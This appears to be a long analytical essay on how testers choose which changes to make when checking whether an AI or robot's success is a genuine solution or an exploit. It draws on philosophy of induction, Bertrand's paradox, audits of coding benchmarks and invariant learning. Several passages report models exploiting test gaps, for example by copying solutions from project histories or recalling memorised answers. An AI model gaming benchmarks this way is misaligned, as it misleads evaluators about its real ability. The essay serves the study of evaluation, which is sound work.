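Experts can often agree on which changes are harmless because people tend to find the same things similar. A tester might therefore use natural categories, such as colour, shape and weight, instead of numerical distance, and change only one at a time.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that it is hard to say what makes a category natural. He defined an object as grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds after t. Buckner explains that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so the mention of a time in its definition is not a good reason to reject "grue". According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About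 Computational Complexity* (2011), Goodman's answer to those who preferred the simpler hypothesis was that simplicity depends on one's language.

The same puzzle affects any attempt to change one detail at a time. Suppose a tester wants to move an experiment from before t to after t without changing the colour of a block. An ordinary English speaker would say a green block has to stay green, but someone who speaks of grue would say it keeps its colour only if it turns blue. The two speakers would disagree about which experiment changed only the time and which also changed the colour.

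Ordinary physical terms cause a problem similar to the one with grue blocks. The robot benchmark THE COLOSSEUM enlarges a basketball to as much as 1.25 times its original diameter. A tester who does this and wants to leave everything else the same must choose whether to keep the ball's mass or its density constant. At the largest size, keeping density constant nearly doubles the ball's weight, because 1.25³ is about 1.95. Mass and density are both natural categories, so requiring natural categories does not settle the choice.

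Counting the properties that two objects share doesn't produce a neutral measure of similarity. Suppose every possible group of objects counts as a property. Four objects can form 16 groups, including the empty one, and any two of the objects appear together in exactly four, so every pair shares the same number of properties. One pair can be more similar than another only if some properties matter more. The encyclopaedia article *Natural kind* quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who made a similar point about learning. Without a "prior spacing of qualities", he wrote, all stimuli would be "equally alike and equally different".

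Quine (1969) thought that people are born with a sense of similarity. He argued that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, even if the green and blue ones are both grue. He admitted that a general notion of similarity had "dubious scientific standing". But in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says the human sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, since it fits nature's regularities well enough to make our expectations reasonably successful. He adds that scientific standards of similarity later develop away from this animal sense.

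Quine's reply gives a tester some reason to trust her judgment about ordinary objects. Most people will agree that a robot is in much the same room after someone paints the wall. But our ancestors never had to judge how similar two simulator time steps are. People also change their standards of similarity to suit their purposes. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. The psychology paper *Respects for Similarity* cites Murphy and Medin's conclusion that there is "no unique answer" to how similar two objects are, because the importance of each feature varies with the context and the task.

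Philosophers are still working on Goodman's puzzle, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) is a recent attempt. Even a successful solution could not distinguish the walking robot from the machine for crossing a frozen lake, because raising the friction changes the ground equally in both cases.

### The overshoot in a heartbeat

Buckner applies Goodman's puzzle to the non-robust features in images. Some researchers dismissed these features as noise, while others saw them as real patterns in the data. He proposes that at least some could be processing artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but weather forecasters use the effect to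 estimate speeds.

The Gibbs phenomenon is an artefact of approximating a signal by adding together sine waves, a common method in signal processing. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum peaks at about 1.09, and adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is therefore useful for locating the jump but not for estimating the signal's value.

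In Buckner's example, doctors process the electrical signal from a patient's heart. The overshoot might help them measure the rhythm of the heartbeat, because it emphasises sudden changes. But if they needed the voltage to set a pacemaker, the overshoot could lead to serious mistakes. He concludes that whether to use it depends on "our purposes and how we interpret it".

A tester could replace the sum of sine waves with a method that does not overshoot. A program that found heartbeats by looking for the overshoot might then fail, even though it had measured the rhythm correctly before. The failure would show that the program relied on the overshoot, but not that it had cheated. A hospital that always processes its signals in the original way might have no objection to the program. Buckner recommends finding out where artefacts come from, which would help the hospital predict when the overshoot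 will appear. The hospital would still have to decide whether it needed a program that works without the overshoot.

A network may detect a real pattern that people can't see, so people's inability to see it is not a good enough reason to reject it. Similarly, some birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, and Buckner points out that the extra colours these birds see in one another's feathers are real. This is an argument against using human similarity as the standard for every task, although it remains sensible for tasks such as labelling photographs for people.

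### The generality problem

A closely related problem arises for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny day and correctly believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The particular process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. To judge its reliability, a philosopher has to treat it as an instance of some repeatable type.

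The process that formed Smith's belief about the tree belongs to countless types. She formed the belief by seeing, by using the shape of a leaf to classify a tree, and by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (glass). Seeing is fairly reliable, but people are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. The generality problem is to say which type's reliability determines whether the belief is justified. A tester needs a perturbation family for the same reason. A robot's single crossing of a floor has no success rate until the tester decides which other crossings to count with it.

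Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give defensible verdicts, and not to rely on the judgment it is supposed to explain. They illustrate the last requirement with a theory that has only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". This theory might give the right answers, but only because someone has already judged the evidence. A perturbation family would have the same defect if it contained exactly the changes that make exploits fail but leave legitimate strategies working.

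Conee and Feldman reject everyday categories because these are too numerous and too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. The philosopher William Alston suggested that every belief-forming process has something like a natural kind, as every person belongs to the human species. Conee and Feldman reply that Smith's process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual, and that these are all plausible natural kinds. They compare it to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is equally an instance of boiling water and of boiling a liquid. The same objection applies to robots. The same laws of physics govern a crossing at a friction of exactly 0.4, on a dry floor and on any floor, so they don't determine which range the tester should use.

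Another proposal selects the narrowest possible type, which contains only processes with all the same causally relevant features. This gives a single answer, but it can count a nonsensical method as perfectly reliable. Suppose Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elms have such leaves, his process is perfectly reliable by this standard. The equivalent invariance test would keep everything that influenced the behaviour the same. Apart from chance, every successful behaviour would then succeed again, so the test could not expose any exploit.

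Frederick Schmitt proposed five constraints on how to choose a process's type, including that processes of the same type should be intrinsically similar, but he gave the constraints no fixed weights. Conee and Feldman object that someone could make even irrelevant factors give acceptable results by changing the weights from case to case. A tester who adjusted her weights after seeing which robots failed could do the same.

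Juan Comesaña later argued that any account of what a belief is based on would also solve the generality problem, although *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that his solution fails. A tester can use a similar idea by finding out through experiment that the sliding robot depends on low friction, and then varying the friction. But she would also find that the walking robot depends on grip. Every behaviour depends on something, so she would still need to know which kinds of dependence the task permits.

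No solution to the generality problem has won wide acceptance, according to a summary on PhilArchive. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, including reliabilism's competitors. If he is right, the problem is a poor reason to prefer another theory to reliabilism. The same may be true of methods for detecting exploits. Someone who reads the log of a cyberattack instead of running an invariance test still has to decide whether to describe the attack as disabling a server or as failing to use the required vulnerability.

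The proposal that carries over best is Mark Heller's. He argued that people can easily call a process reliable in ordinary conversation because the context determines which type they mean. Conee and Feldman accept that this sometimes happens. Suppose Jones says he can try to start his old car by rolling it down a hill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, his listeners know which process he means. But when he says that Smith knows there is a maple tree nearby, nobody has listed any processes, and Conee and Feldman find nothing "beyond the speaker's intentions" to narrow the choice. A designer who lists the floors a robot must cross helps a tester in the same way that Jones helped his listeners by listing the ways to start his car.

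## Changes the task statement leaves open

A designer can use the task statement to list the floors a robot must cross. This suggests another way to choose the perturbation family, in which the tester keeps fixed every detail the statement mentions and may vary everything else. If the statement doesn't mention the colour of the walls, for example, she may repaint them. She could choose the perturbations from the written statement without knowing what the designer had in mind.

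The clearest model for this rule comes from probability theory. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) solved a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published in 1889. He based his solution on what the puzzle left unspecified.

### Bertrand's random chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Suppose someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and then picks a chord at random. Bertrand's puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. There are at least three answers, depending on which possibilities count as equally likely:

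- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction at random. The possible directions span 180°, and the chord is longer than a side if it falls within the triangle's 60° angle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, and longer chords are closer. The probability is 1/2.
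- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint is inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Jaynes disagreed with most writers, who had concluded that "at random" was too vague for the question to have an answer. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, and noticed that the question does not specify the circle's size or position, or the direction the observer is facing. If there is a definite answer, it cannot depend on any of these. He wrote that "every circumstance left unspecified in the statement of a problem defines an invariance property".

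A simplified version of his argument uses F(x), the probability that the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint is at most a fraction x of the radius. The answer to Bertrand's question is F(1/2). All three methods treat every direction alike, so orientation does not help to choose between them.

Size rules out one method. Draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a fraction a of the original. Any straw that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each. If size makes no difference, the straws that cross the smaller circle must be spread over it in the same way as all the straws are spread over the larger one. For any fraction b, therefore,

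F(ab) / F(a) = F(b).

This requires F(x) = x^q for some positive number q, and the answer to the puzzle is then (1/2)^q. The second method has q = 1 and the third has q = 2. The first method doesn't fit, because if it gave 1/3 for one circle, the same straws would give about 48% for a circle half the size.

Moving the circle slightly determines the value of q. The move changes each straw's distance from the centre, but a narrow bundle of parallel straws still has the same width and the same probability of landing where it did. The probability per centimetre must therefore be the same at every distance from the centre, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched the prediction.

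Jaynes also applied the rule to poker, where it resembles a test for cheating. A poker problem does not specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the probability of a given hand should not depend on that order. If it does, the dealer has not shuffled properly, and shuffling this way consistently takes a skill that people generally regard as dishonest. Someone who rearranged the pack before the shuffle to expose such a dealer would be running an invariance test, using a perturbation that changes something the problem leaves unspecified.

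### Straws, darts and falling sticks

One objection is that a statement leaves out indefinitely many details. Jaynes's examples include the brightness of the star Betelgeuse and the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay. He accepted that the answer must not depend on them, but said that this does not help unless someone already thought they might matter. He added that a problem's author should state every circumstance that common sense suggests could influence the result. The rule therefore relies on the author having applied common sense, because an omission is informative only if the author would have mentioned the detail had it mattered.

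A problem can also leave so much unspecified that it has no answer. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and someone wants the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If every proportion of wine from 50% to 100% is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it is 1/3, because a mixture with three-quarters wine has one part water to three parts wine. Jaynes suggested that this problem leaves so much open that no solution could satisfy all the resulting requirements. The puzzle about the two trains had the same difficulty, since no answer to it could remain valid under every renaming.

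The most serious objection is that people can vary the same unstated detail in different ways. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries by changing how someone picks the chord.

To get 1/4, he imagines darts with straws attached. After a dart lands, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle should not change the probability that a dart hits a particular patch of floor. Every patch inside the circle is therefore equally likely, which gives q = 2.

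Drory gets 1/3 by standing a pointed stick on the edge of the circle and letting it fall. He must then compare two sizes of circle by drawing them touching at the point where the stick stands, whereas Jaynes drew them with the same centre. The falling stick makes the same angle in both circles, so the chords are either both longer than the sides of their triangles or both shorter. The answer therefore doesn't depend on size, although the earlier argument rejected 1/3 because it did. In Drory's 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords, or 34%, were longer than the triangle's side.

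Drory concludes that the straw-tossing experiment did not confirm an independent argument, because the argument had described straw-tossing from the start. *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (Shackel, 2007) also argues that the appeal to symmetry fails to resolve the paradox. Drory still considers the symmetries a good way to calculate the probabilities once someone has said how the chord is to be picked.

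### Silence in a prompt

The rule is appealing for AI tasks because a prompt is as public and as easy to check as a declared purpose. It also permits some clearly fair tests. For example, a request for a program that squares whole numbers does not limit them to the first twelve, so a tester may try 13, which would expose a hard-coded table of answers.

Applied literally, however, the rule permits far too many changes, because prompts rarely specify background conditions. The prompt "Cross the floor" does not specify gravity or a power supply, and a prompt for a program rarely specifies that the computer must be able to run the programming language.

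A tester could exclude changes that defeat every available solver, but other changes defeat only some of them. Suppose a prompt does not mention an operating system, and one program works only on Windows while another works on both Windows and Linux. A company whose computers all use Windows has no reason to consider the first program an exploit, but a company that publishes software for everyone might reasonably reject it, even though both used the same prompt.

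A prompt also cannot contain a full explanation of its own words. A request for a list of labels "in order" could mean numerical order, which puts 9 before 10 and 100, or alphabetical order, which puts 9 after them. The author could define "order", but the reader would have to interpret the words of the definition too.

Drory's objection also applies here. Suppose a shop asks for a program that counts yesterday's orders, without mentioning a time zone. One tester changes the computer's time zone and requires the count to stay the same, because the orders have not changed. Another makes the same change but requires the program to use the new local midnight, because "yesterday" depends on where you are. An order that arrives at 23:30 on Monday in London arrives at 00:30 on Tuesday in Paris. A program that always uses London time therefore passes the first test but can fail the second, while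 one that uses the computer's setting passes the second but can fail the first. The testers would flag different programs even though both varied something the request left open.

### Unstated requirements in coding benchmarks

Audits of coding benchmarks show how often tests don't match the task statement. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives a model an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, and hidden tests check the model's solution. Choosing these tests is similar to choosing perturbations, although the tests don't alter a finished behaviour. In both cases the designer must decide which details the task leaves open, because a fair test must accept solutions that differ only in those details.

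OpenAI tried to make the benchmark fairer in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, looking for vague descriptions and tests that could reject correct solutions, and OpenAI kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems were faulty:

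| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the description does not specify ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

Hidden tests therefore enforced unstated details in about 54% of the audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, even though three experts had approved each one.

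In one case of a narrow test, a user wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The maintainers' solution included a function called "get_annotation", which the hidden tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. The rule that unstated details may vary correctly allows a different name here.

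A wide test is harder for the rule to classify. For example, the function "nthroot_mod" looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses zero when a is divisible by p. The maintainers' change also addressed two other issues, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

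The same change also made the function work when p is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). The issue doesn't state that p must be prime, so a tester could take that as permission to try a composite p and blame the model if the program failed. A mathematician might answer that p conventionally stands for a prime. The issue doesn't specify the function's name either, which lets the solver choose one, but the omission about p seems to let the tester choose which values to try. To decide who gets the choice, a reader needs knowledge of mathematics and software that isn't in the issue.

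A tester also cannot hold fixed everything the text mentions. The issue illustrates the bug with a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, and if she had to keep those values, a program that returned zero only for them would pass. A reader can easily tell that the numbers are only an example, because the issue also describes the bug in general terms. But the rule about silence makes no exception for examples.

Unstated requirements can favour a model that already knows the answer. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly call for. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had probably appeared around Django 4.1. The model also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which OpenAI treats as a sign that it had seen the answers in training. Such a test is likely to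 fail a model that works only from the description and pass one that remembers the maintainers' solution, so a failure would make it less likely that the model had relied on leaked answers.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

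OpenAI sorts most of the faults into four types. Overly strict tests, its new name for narrow tests, enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify. Underspecified prompts, which it used to call wide tests, omit requirements that the tests enforce and a solver could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests, a fault that has little to do with what the prompt leaves out. Low-coverage tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

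The agents found low-coverage tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. If each broken task counts once under its main fault, other faults account for about 23% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 25% in the engineers'. The two reviews therefore differed mostly over how many tests were too lenient, though they may also have found the other faults in different tasks.

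Reviewers could not find these faults by checking whether the prompt mentions each requirement, because a solver can infer some requirements from the rest of the project. OpenAI distinguishes true underspecification from "reasonable task ambiguity", which a solver can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. For example, if all the similar functions in a project return a list, a solver should probably return one too, even if the issue doesn't mention it.

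OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, where maintainers and contributors write issues for one another, can discuss whatever is unclear, and write tests to check one particular change. Copying tasks from real projects can also give models access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. If a prompt does not forbid looking there, and anything not forbidden is allowed, then the copying was allowed, even though it defeats the purpose of the benchmark.

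### How much a careful statement can settle

Developers can find many of these gaps before they use a task. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection prepared tasks for training its Beam language model. The company compared the hidden tests with the "solver-visible specification", which includes the problem statement and whatever the solver can see in the project.

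One AI judge looked for tasks where the visible information allowed several reasonable solutions but the tests accepted only some of them. Where practical, it wrote and ran an alternative solution to show that the tests wrongly rejected it. A second judge listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. During training, other AI judges examined successful solutions to see whether they had exploited gaps in the tests or whether the tests "required unsupported assumptions".

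These checks are more useful than comparing a prompt with a list of details. If a judge produces a working alternative that the tests reject, other people can inspect it and decide whether it is a fair reading. The judges still have to interpret the task to decide which solutions are reasonable. In an earlier round of review, the Reflection Team asked for three judgments on each criterion and discarded a task if even one valid judgment was negative. A company choosing from several million candidate tasks can do this, but a tester who wants to know whether a robot's particular success was an exploit can't discard the robot's task because it is ambiguous.

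Careful wording works best when the answer is a number. The Reflection Team found that some science questions were marked inconsistently because they didn't specify the units, the precision or a constant such as the acceleration due to gravity. If the acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared, an object dropped in a vacuum falls 490 metres in ten seconds, but with 9.81 it falls 490.5 metres. A strict grader would accept only one of these. The team added the missing information to such questions so that correct reasoning would always lead to the expected answer.

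In one part of this work, a model used the reference answer to rewrite each question so that only that answer was correct. Someone had therefore chosen the answer before the question became precise. Likewise, a designer decides on a range of friction before writing it down.

If every detail the statement doesn't list may vary, the family includes changes that would defeat any solution, as with gravity and oysters. The designer could also avoid this problem by reversing the rule, so that unlisted details stay as they were in the nominal environment. The tester would then need very little judgment, but could make only the changes the designer had thought of, which would leave out some of those most likely to expose an exploit. For example, nobody specifying an oscillator would have listed the computers near Bird and Layzell's circuit, so that circuit would have passed.

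A careful task statement can fix numerical ranges, units, required names and forbidden methods. It can also provide defaults for some of the details it omits, but these often need words such as "reasonable". When a task does not specify a file format, the Reflection Team wants the grader to accept a range of reasonable formats. A spreadsheet and a plain text table probably qualify, while a photograph of a handwritten table probably doesn't. The task statement is unlikely to list every case.

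Longer instructions reduce this work but don't eliminate it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a short and a long version of a task in which a model has to combine two branches of a software project, or separate lines of work on the same code. The short version omits requirements that a solver could infer from the context or from common sense, such as the rule against altering the project's existing history. The long version includes that rule and specifies which software the model may use and which files it should keep. But it also requires the model to resolve every conflict between the branches so that "the intent of both feature branches is preserved". To check this, a tester has to work out what the programmers who wrote those branches were trying to do.

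## Changes taken from data or from the conditions of use

A tester has to interpret part of any task statement, however long. She could instead look for facts that settle which details to vary. She might learn from records of past cases which details don't reliably indicate the right answer, or she could measure how often each detail varies where the system will be used.

### Letting data pick out the unreliable features

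Suppose a program has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them, so it can do well by relying on the background. But the photographs may come from several environments, or batches of data collected in different circumstances. Water may then be strongly linked to waterbirds in one batch and weakly in another, while the link between webbed feet and waterbirds stays the same. Invariant learning is a family of methods that keep the features whose relation to the answer is stable across environments and discard the rest, which researchers call spurious. A tester could use the discarded features to choose her perturbations, changing the backgrounds but not the feet.

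These methods normally need data that somebody has already divided into environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) write in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that the division should define "variation the algorithm should become invariant or robust to". Whoever divides the data therefore more or less chooses the perturbation family.

Creager and colleagues try to infer the division from the data. They train an ordinary classifier, search for the two groups of training examples between which its features are least stable, and then run invariant learning on those groups. With the bird photographs, one group contained mostly birds on their usual background and the other mostly birds on the wrong one. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background improved by 18% over ordinary training.

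The procedure works best if the ordinary classifier relies entirely on the spurious feature. The search then separates the photographs in which the background matches the bird from those in which it doesn't, and the next classifier learns to ignore backgrounds. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that this ideal case requires knowing in advance the spurious feature or a classifier that extracts it. Ordinary training sometimes happens to produce such a classifier. But if it produced one that looked only at the feet, the same search would separate the photographs by feet, and the next classifier would learn to ignore them.

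### Two explanations of the same images

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the data alone cannot rule out this mistake. In their example, each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in one of two colours and has a label of 0 or 1. One colour goes mostly with label 0 and the other with label 1. The pooled images from two equally large environments look like this:

| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
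|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

At least two processes could have produced these images:

- Shape comes first. Someone draws a 0 or a 1 at random and gives it a label that matches the shape 75% of the time. She then chooses a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape is the stable feature and colour is spurious.
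- Colour comes first. Someone picks a colour at random and gives it a label that matches the colour 85% of the time. She then draws a shape that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Colour is the stable feature and shape is spurious.

Both processes produce the percentages in the table, so they can't be distinguished from pooled images, however many there are. An algorithm that chooses how to divide the images can also find support for either process. If it divides them by whether colour matches the label, colour looks unreliable, because it is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. If it divides them by whether shape matches the label, shape looks unreliable instead, and colour is right 85% of the time in both groups.

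Lin and colleagues built a dataset from each process and tested classifiers on new images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments (Creager and colleagues) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

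Inferring the environments worked well when shape was stable and very badly when colour was stable. Invariant learning with the true environments worked in both cases.

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalises the example. When data from several environments are pooled, another process can produce exactly the same distribution but have different stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. The proof constructs such a process.

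1. Draw S first, with the frequencies it has in the data, and treat it as the cause of the label.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and use it to choose Y with the probabilities that the data give for that value of S. For example, if the colour indicates a 1, the label is 1 whenever the number is above 0.15.
3. Draw another random number, and use it to choose V with the probabilities that the data give for those values of S and Y.

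The probability of any combination is then

P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | S, Y) = P(V, S, Y),

which is the original distribution. With the digits, colour, label and shape all indicate 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 31.875%. They all indicate 0 equally often, which gives the 63.75% in the table. When there are several stable features, the proof exchanges one of them for the spurious ones.

The construction uses only the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, so a better algorithm cannot overcome it. To succeed, a method must add an assumption, for example that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues think such assumptions explain the successes of earlier methods, and they ask researchers to state them more openly.

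### Adding a date or a location

Their own solution uses an auxiliary variable Z, an extra piece of information about each example, such as the date or place of a photograph. Suppose each digit has a date. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in the first half of the year and 90% in the second, while shape matched it 75% of the time in both halves, the dates would favour the explanation in which shape comes first.

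The method, also called ZIN, looks for a rule ρ that sorts the examples into environments by their value of Z. Let H(Y | V) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once V is known. Z must meet two conditions:

H(Y | V, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | V) for every rule ρ,

H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some rule ρ and some positive number C.

Z must add no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide, and it must expose the instability of every spurious feature. Under some technical assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to find the stable features. They are also necessary, because ZIN discards some stable features if Z fails the first condition and keeps any spurious feature that Z fails to expose. The label itself can't serve as Z, because sorting the examples by label makes even a stable feature look unstable.

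Choosing Z therefore takes some knowledge of what causes the label. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues classified land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data, training on places outside Africa and testing on places in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate as Z scored 62.5%, and ZIN with location as Z scored 66.1%. They explain that climate did worse because it contains information about land cover. But location surely contains some too, since anyone can guess from coordinates in the middle of the Sahara that there is no grassland there. Using location as Z was therefore a judgment that the condition held well enough.

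This requires less of a tester than deciding which of a thousand features matter, because she has to defend only one variable and other people can check her causal claims against evidence. However, she also has to want features that are stable in this sense, which Lin and colleagues define as the direct causes of the label. A doctor diagnosing flu instead looks for its effects, such as fever. If some hospitals give patients fever medicine before taking their temperature, the relation between temperature and flu will vary between hospitals, and the method could discard temperature even though a doctor would still want to know it.

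*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses a similar judgment about photographs of insects, which often contain flowers. Some researchers called the flowers spurious because they are not part of an insect. The paper argues that such judgments come from how researchers interpret the intended task, not from the data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which audits features that predict what a community rewards, likewise separates a "testable half" of spuriousness from a "normative half". Tests can establish whether a feature works only through some other channel, but somebody has to decide whether that channel is a legitimate part of what the community rewards.

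### Later results

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to find the auxiliary variable automatically by looking for features that are statistically independent of the label. They assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only if the causal structure makes them so, not because two influences happen to cancel out. Under this assumption, such a feature meets the condition about stable features, but it must also be related to the spurious features to expose them. The method scored about 68% on the African land cover data, slightly better than ZIN with location. It would not help with the digits, because shape and colour both predict the label and there is no third feature.

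Pooled data can reveal more if they have a known mathematical form. Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, consider variables that depend on one another linearly, with noise that follows a bell curve. If each source of data differs by a change to at most one variable, their algorithm can separate the pooled data into its sources. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists other conditions under which unlabelled mixtures remain identifiable. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, infer environments from a neural network's prediction errors, and report that their divisions quickly converge to the true ones. These results limit the practical reach of Theorem 1 but don't contradict it, because the theorem applies only when no further assumptions are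 made about the data. To rely on such methods, a tester would need a reason to think her data had the right form.

Even when the true environments are known, a stable set of features may include irrelevant ones. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, if the environments differ in the right ways, a set of features is stable exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. A stable set could therefore include the colour of a laboratory wall, and a tester who left every stable feature alone might never repaint the wall. Only the smallest stable set consists of the direct causes alone. Stability is also hard to test with limited data. Two natural tests that should have wrongly rejected stable sets 5% of the time did so 49% and 100% of the time.

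The answer also depends on which environments somebody collected. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two possible sets of stable features, and adding a third left only one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that if the environments don't differ in how they affect the spurious features, even unlimited data may not identify the stable ones. In one setting, halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed. They also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but no fast algorithm could, if a related problem is as hard as they assume.

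A tester who suspects an exploit may have data from only one environment. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if a shortcut works equally well in all the training environments, the data do not show that it is unstable. If a robot has only crossed floors with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tester cannot tell from its records how it would behave on other floors. She can run new trials, but she must first choose which floors to use.

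### Measuring the place of use

The designer could choose the floors the robot will be used on. This would sometimes give a different result from invariant learning. If shape is the stable feature in the digit example, it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, but colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in the two original environments. Someone who will use the classifier only in environments like those should prefer colour, even though it is spurious. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) similarly uses measurements from each environment to decide when a spurious feature is worth using.

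Under this rule, testers vary each detail as often as it varies where the system will work. The slider from the earlier example succeeds at friction of 0.45 or below, and the walker at 0.35 or above. Suppose a fish-processing plant has wet floors with friction spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, and a dry warehouse has floors with friction from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Place of use | Slider | Walker |
|---|---|---|
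| Fish plant, 0.2–0.4 | 100% | 25% |
| Warehouse, 0.5–0.9 | 0% | 100% |

The walker's 25% comes from floors with friction between 0.35 and 0.4, which make up a quarter of the plant's range. Anyone with a friction meter could check these ranges, and the robots' makers could not change them by arguing about what counts as a normal floor, although somebody did choose to put the robot in the fish plant.

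If a company uses its robots in both places, the mixture matters as well. Let q be the share of crossings that take place in the fish plant. Then

slider's score = q,

walker's score = 0.25q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.75q.

With a pass mark of 80%, the slider passes if q is at least 80%, the walker passes if q is at most about 27%, and neither passes in between. The company's managers can change q by signing a contract with another fish plant, which would change the verdict on both robots without changing either robot.

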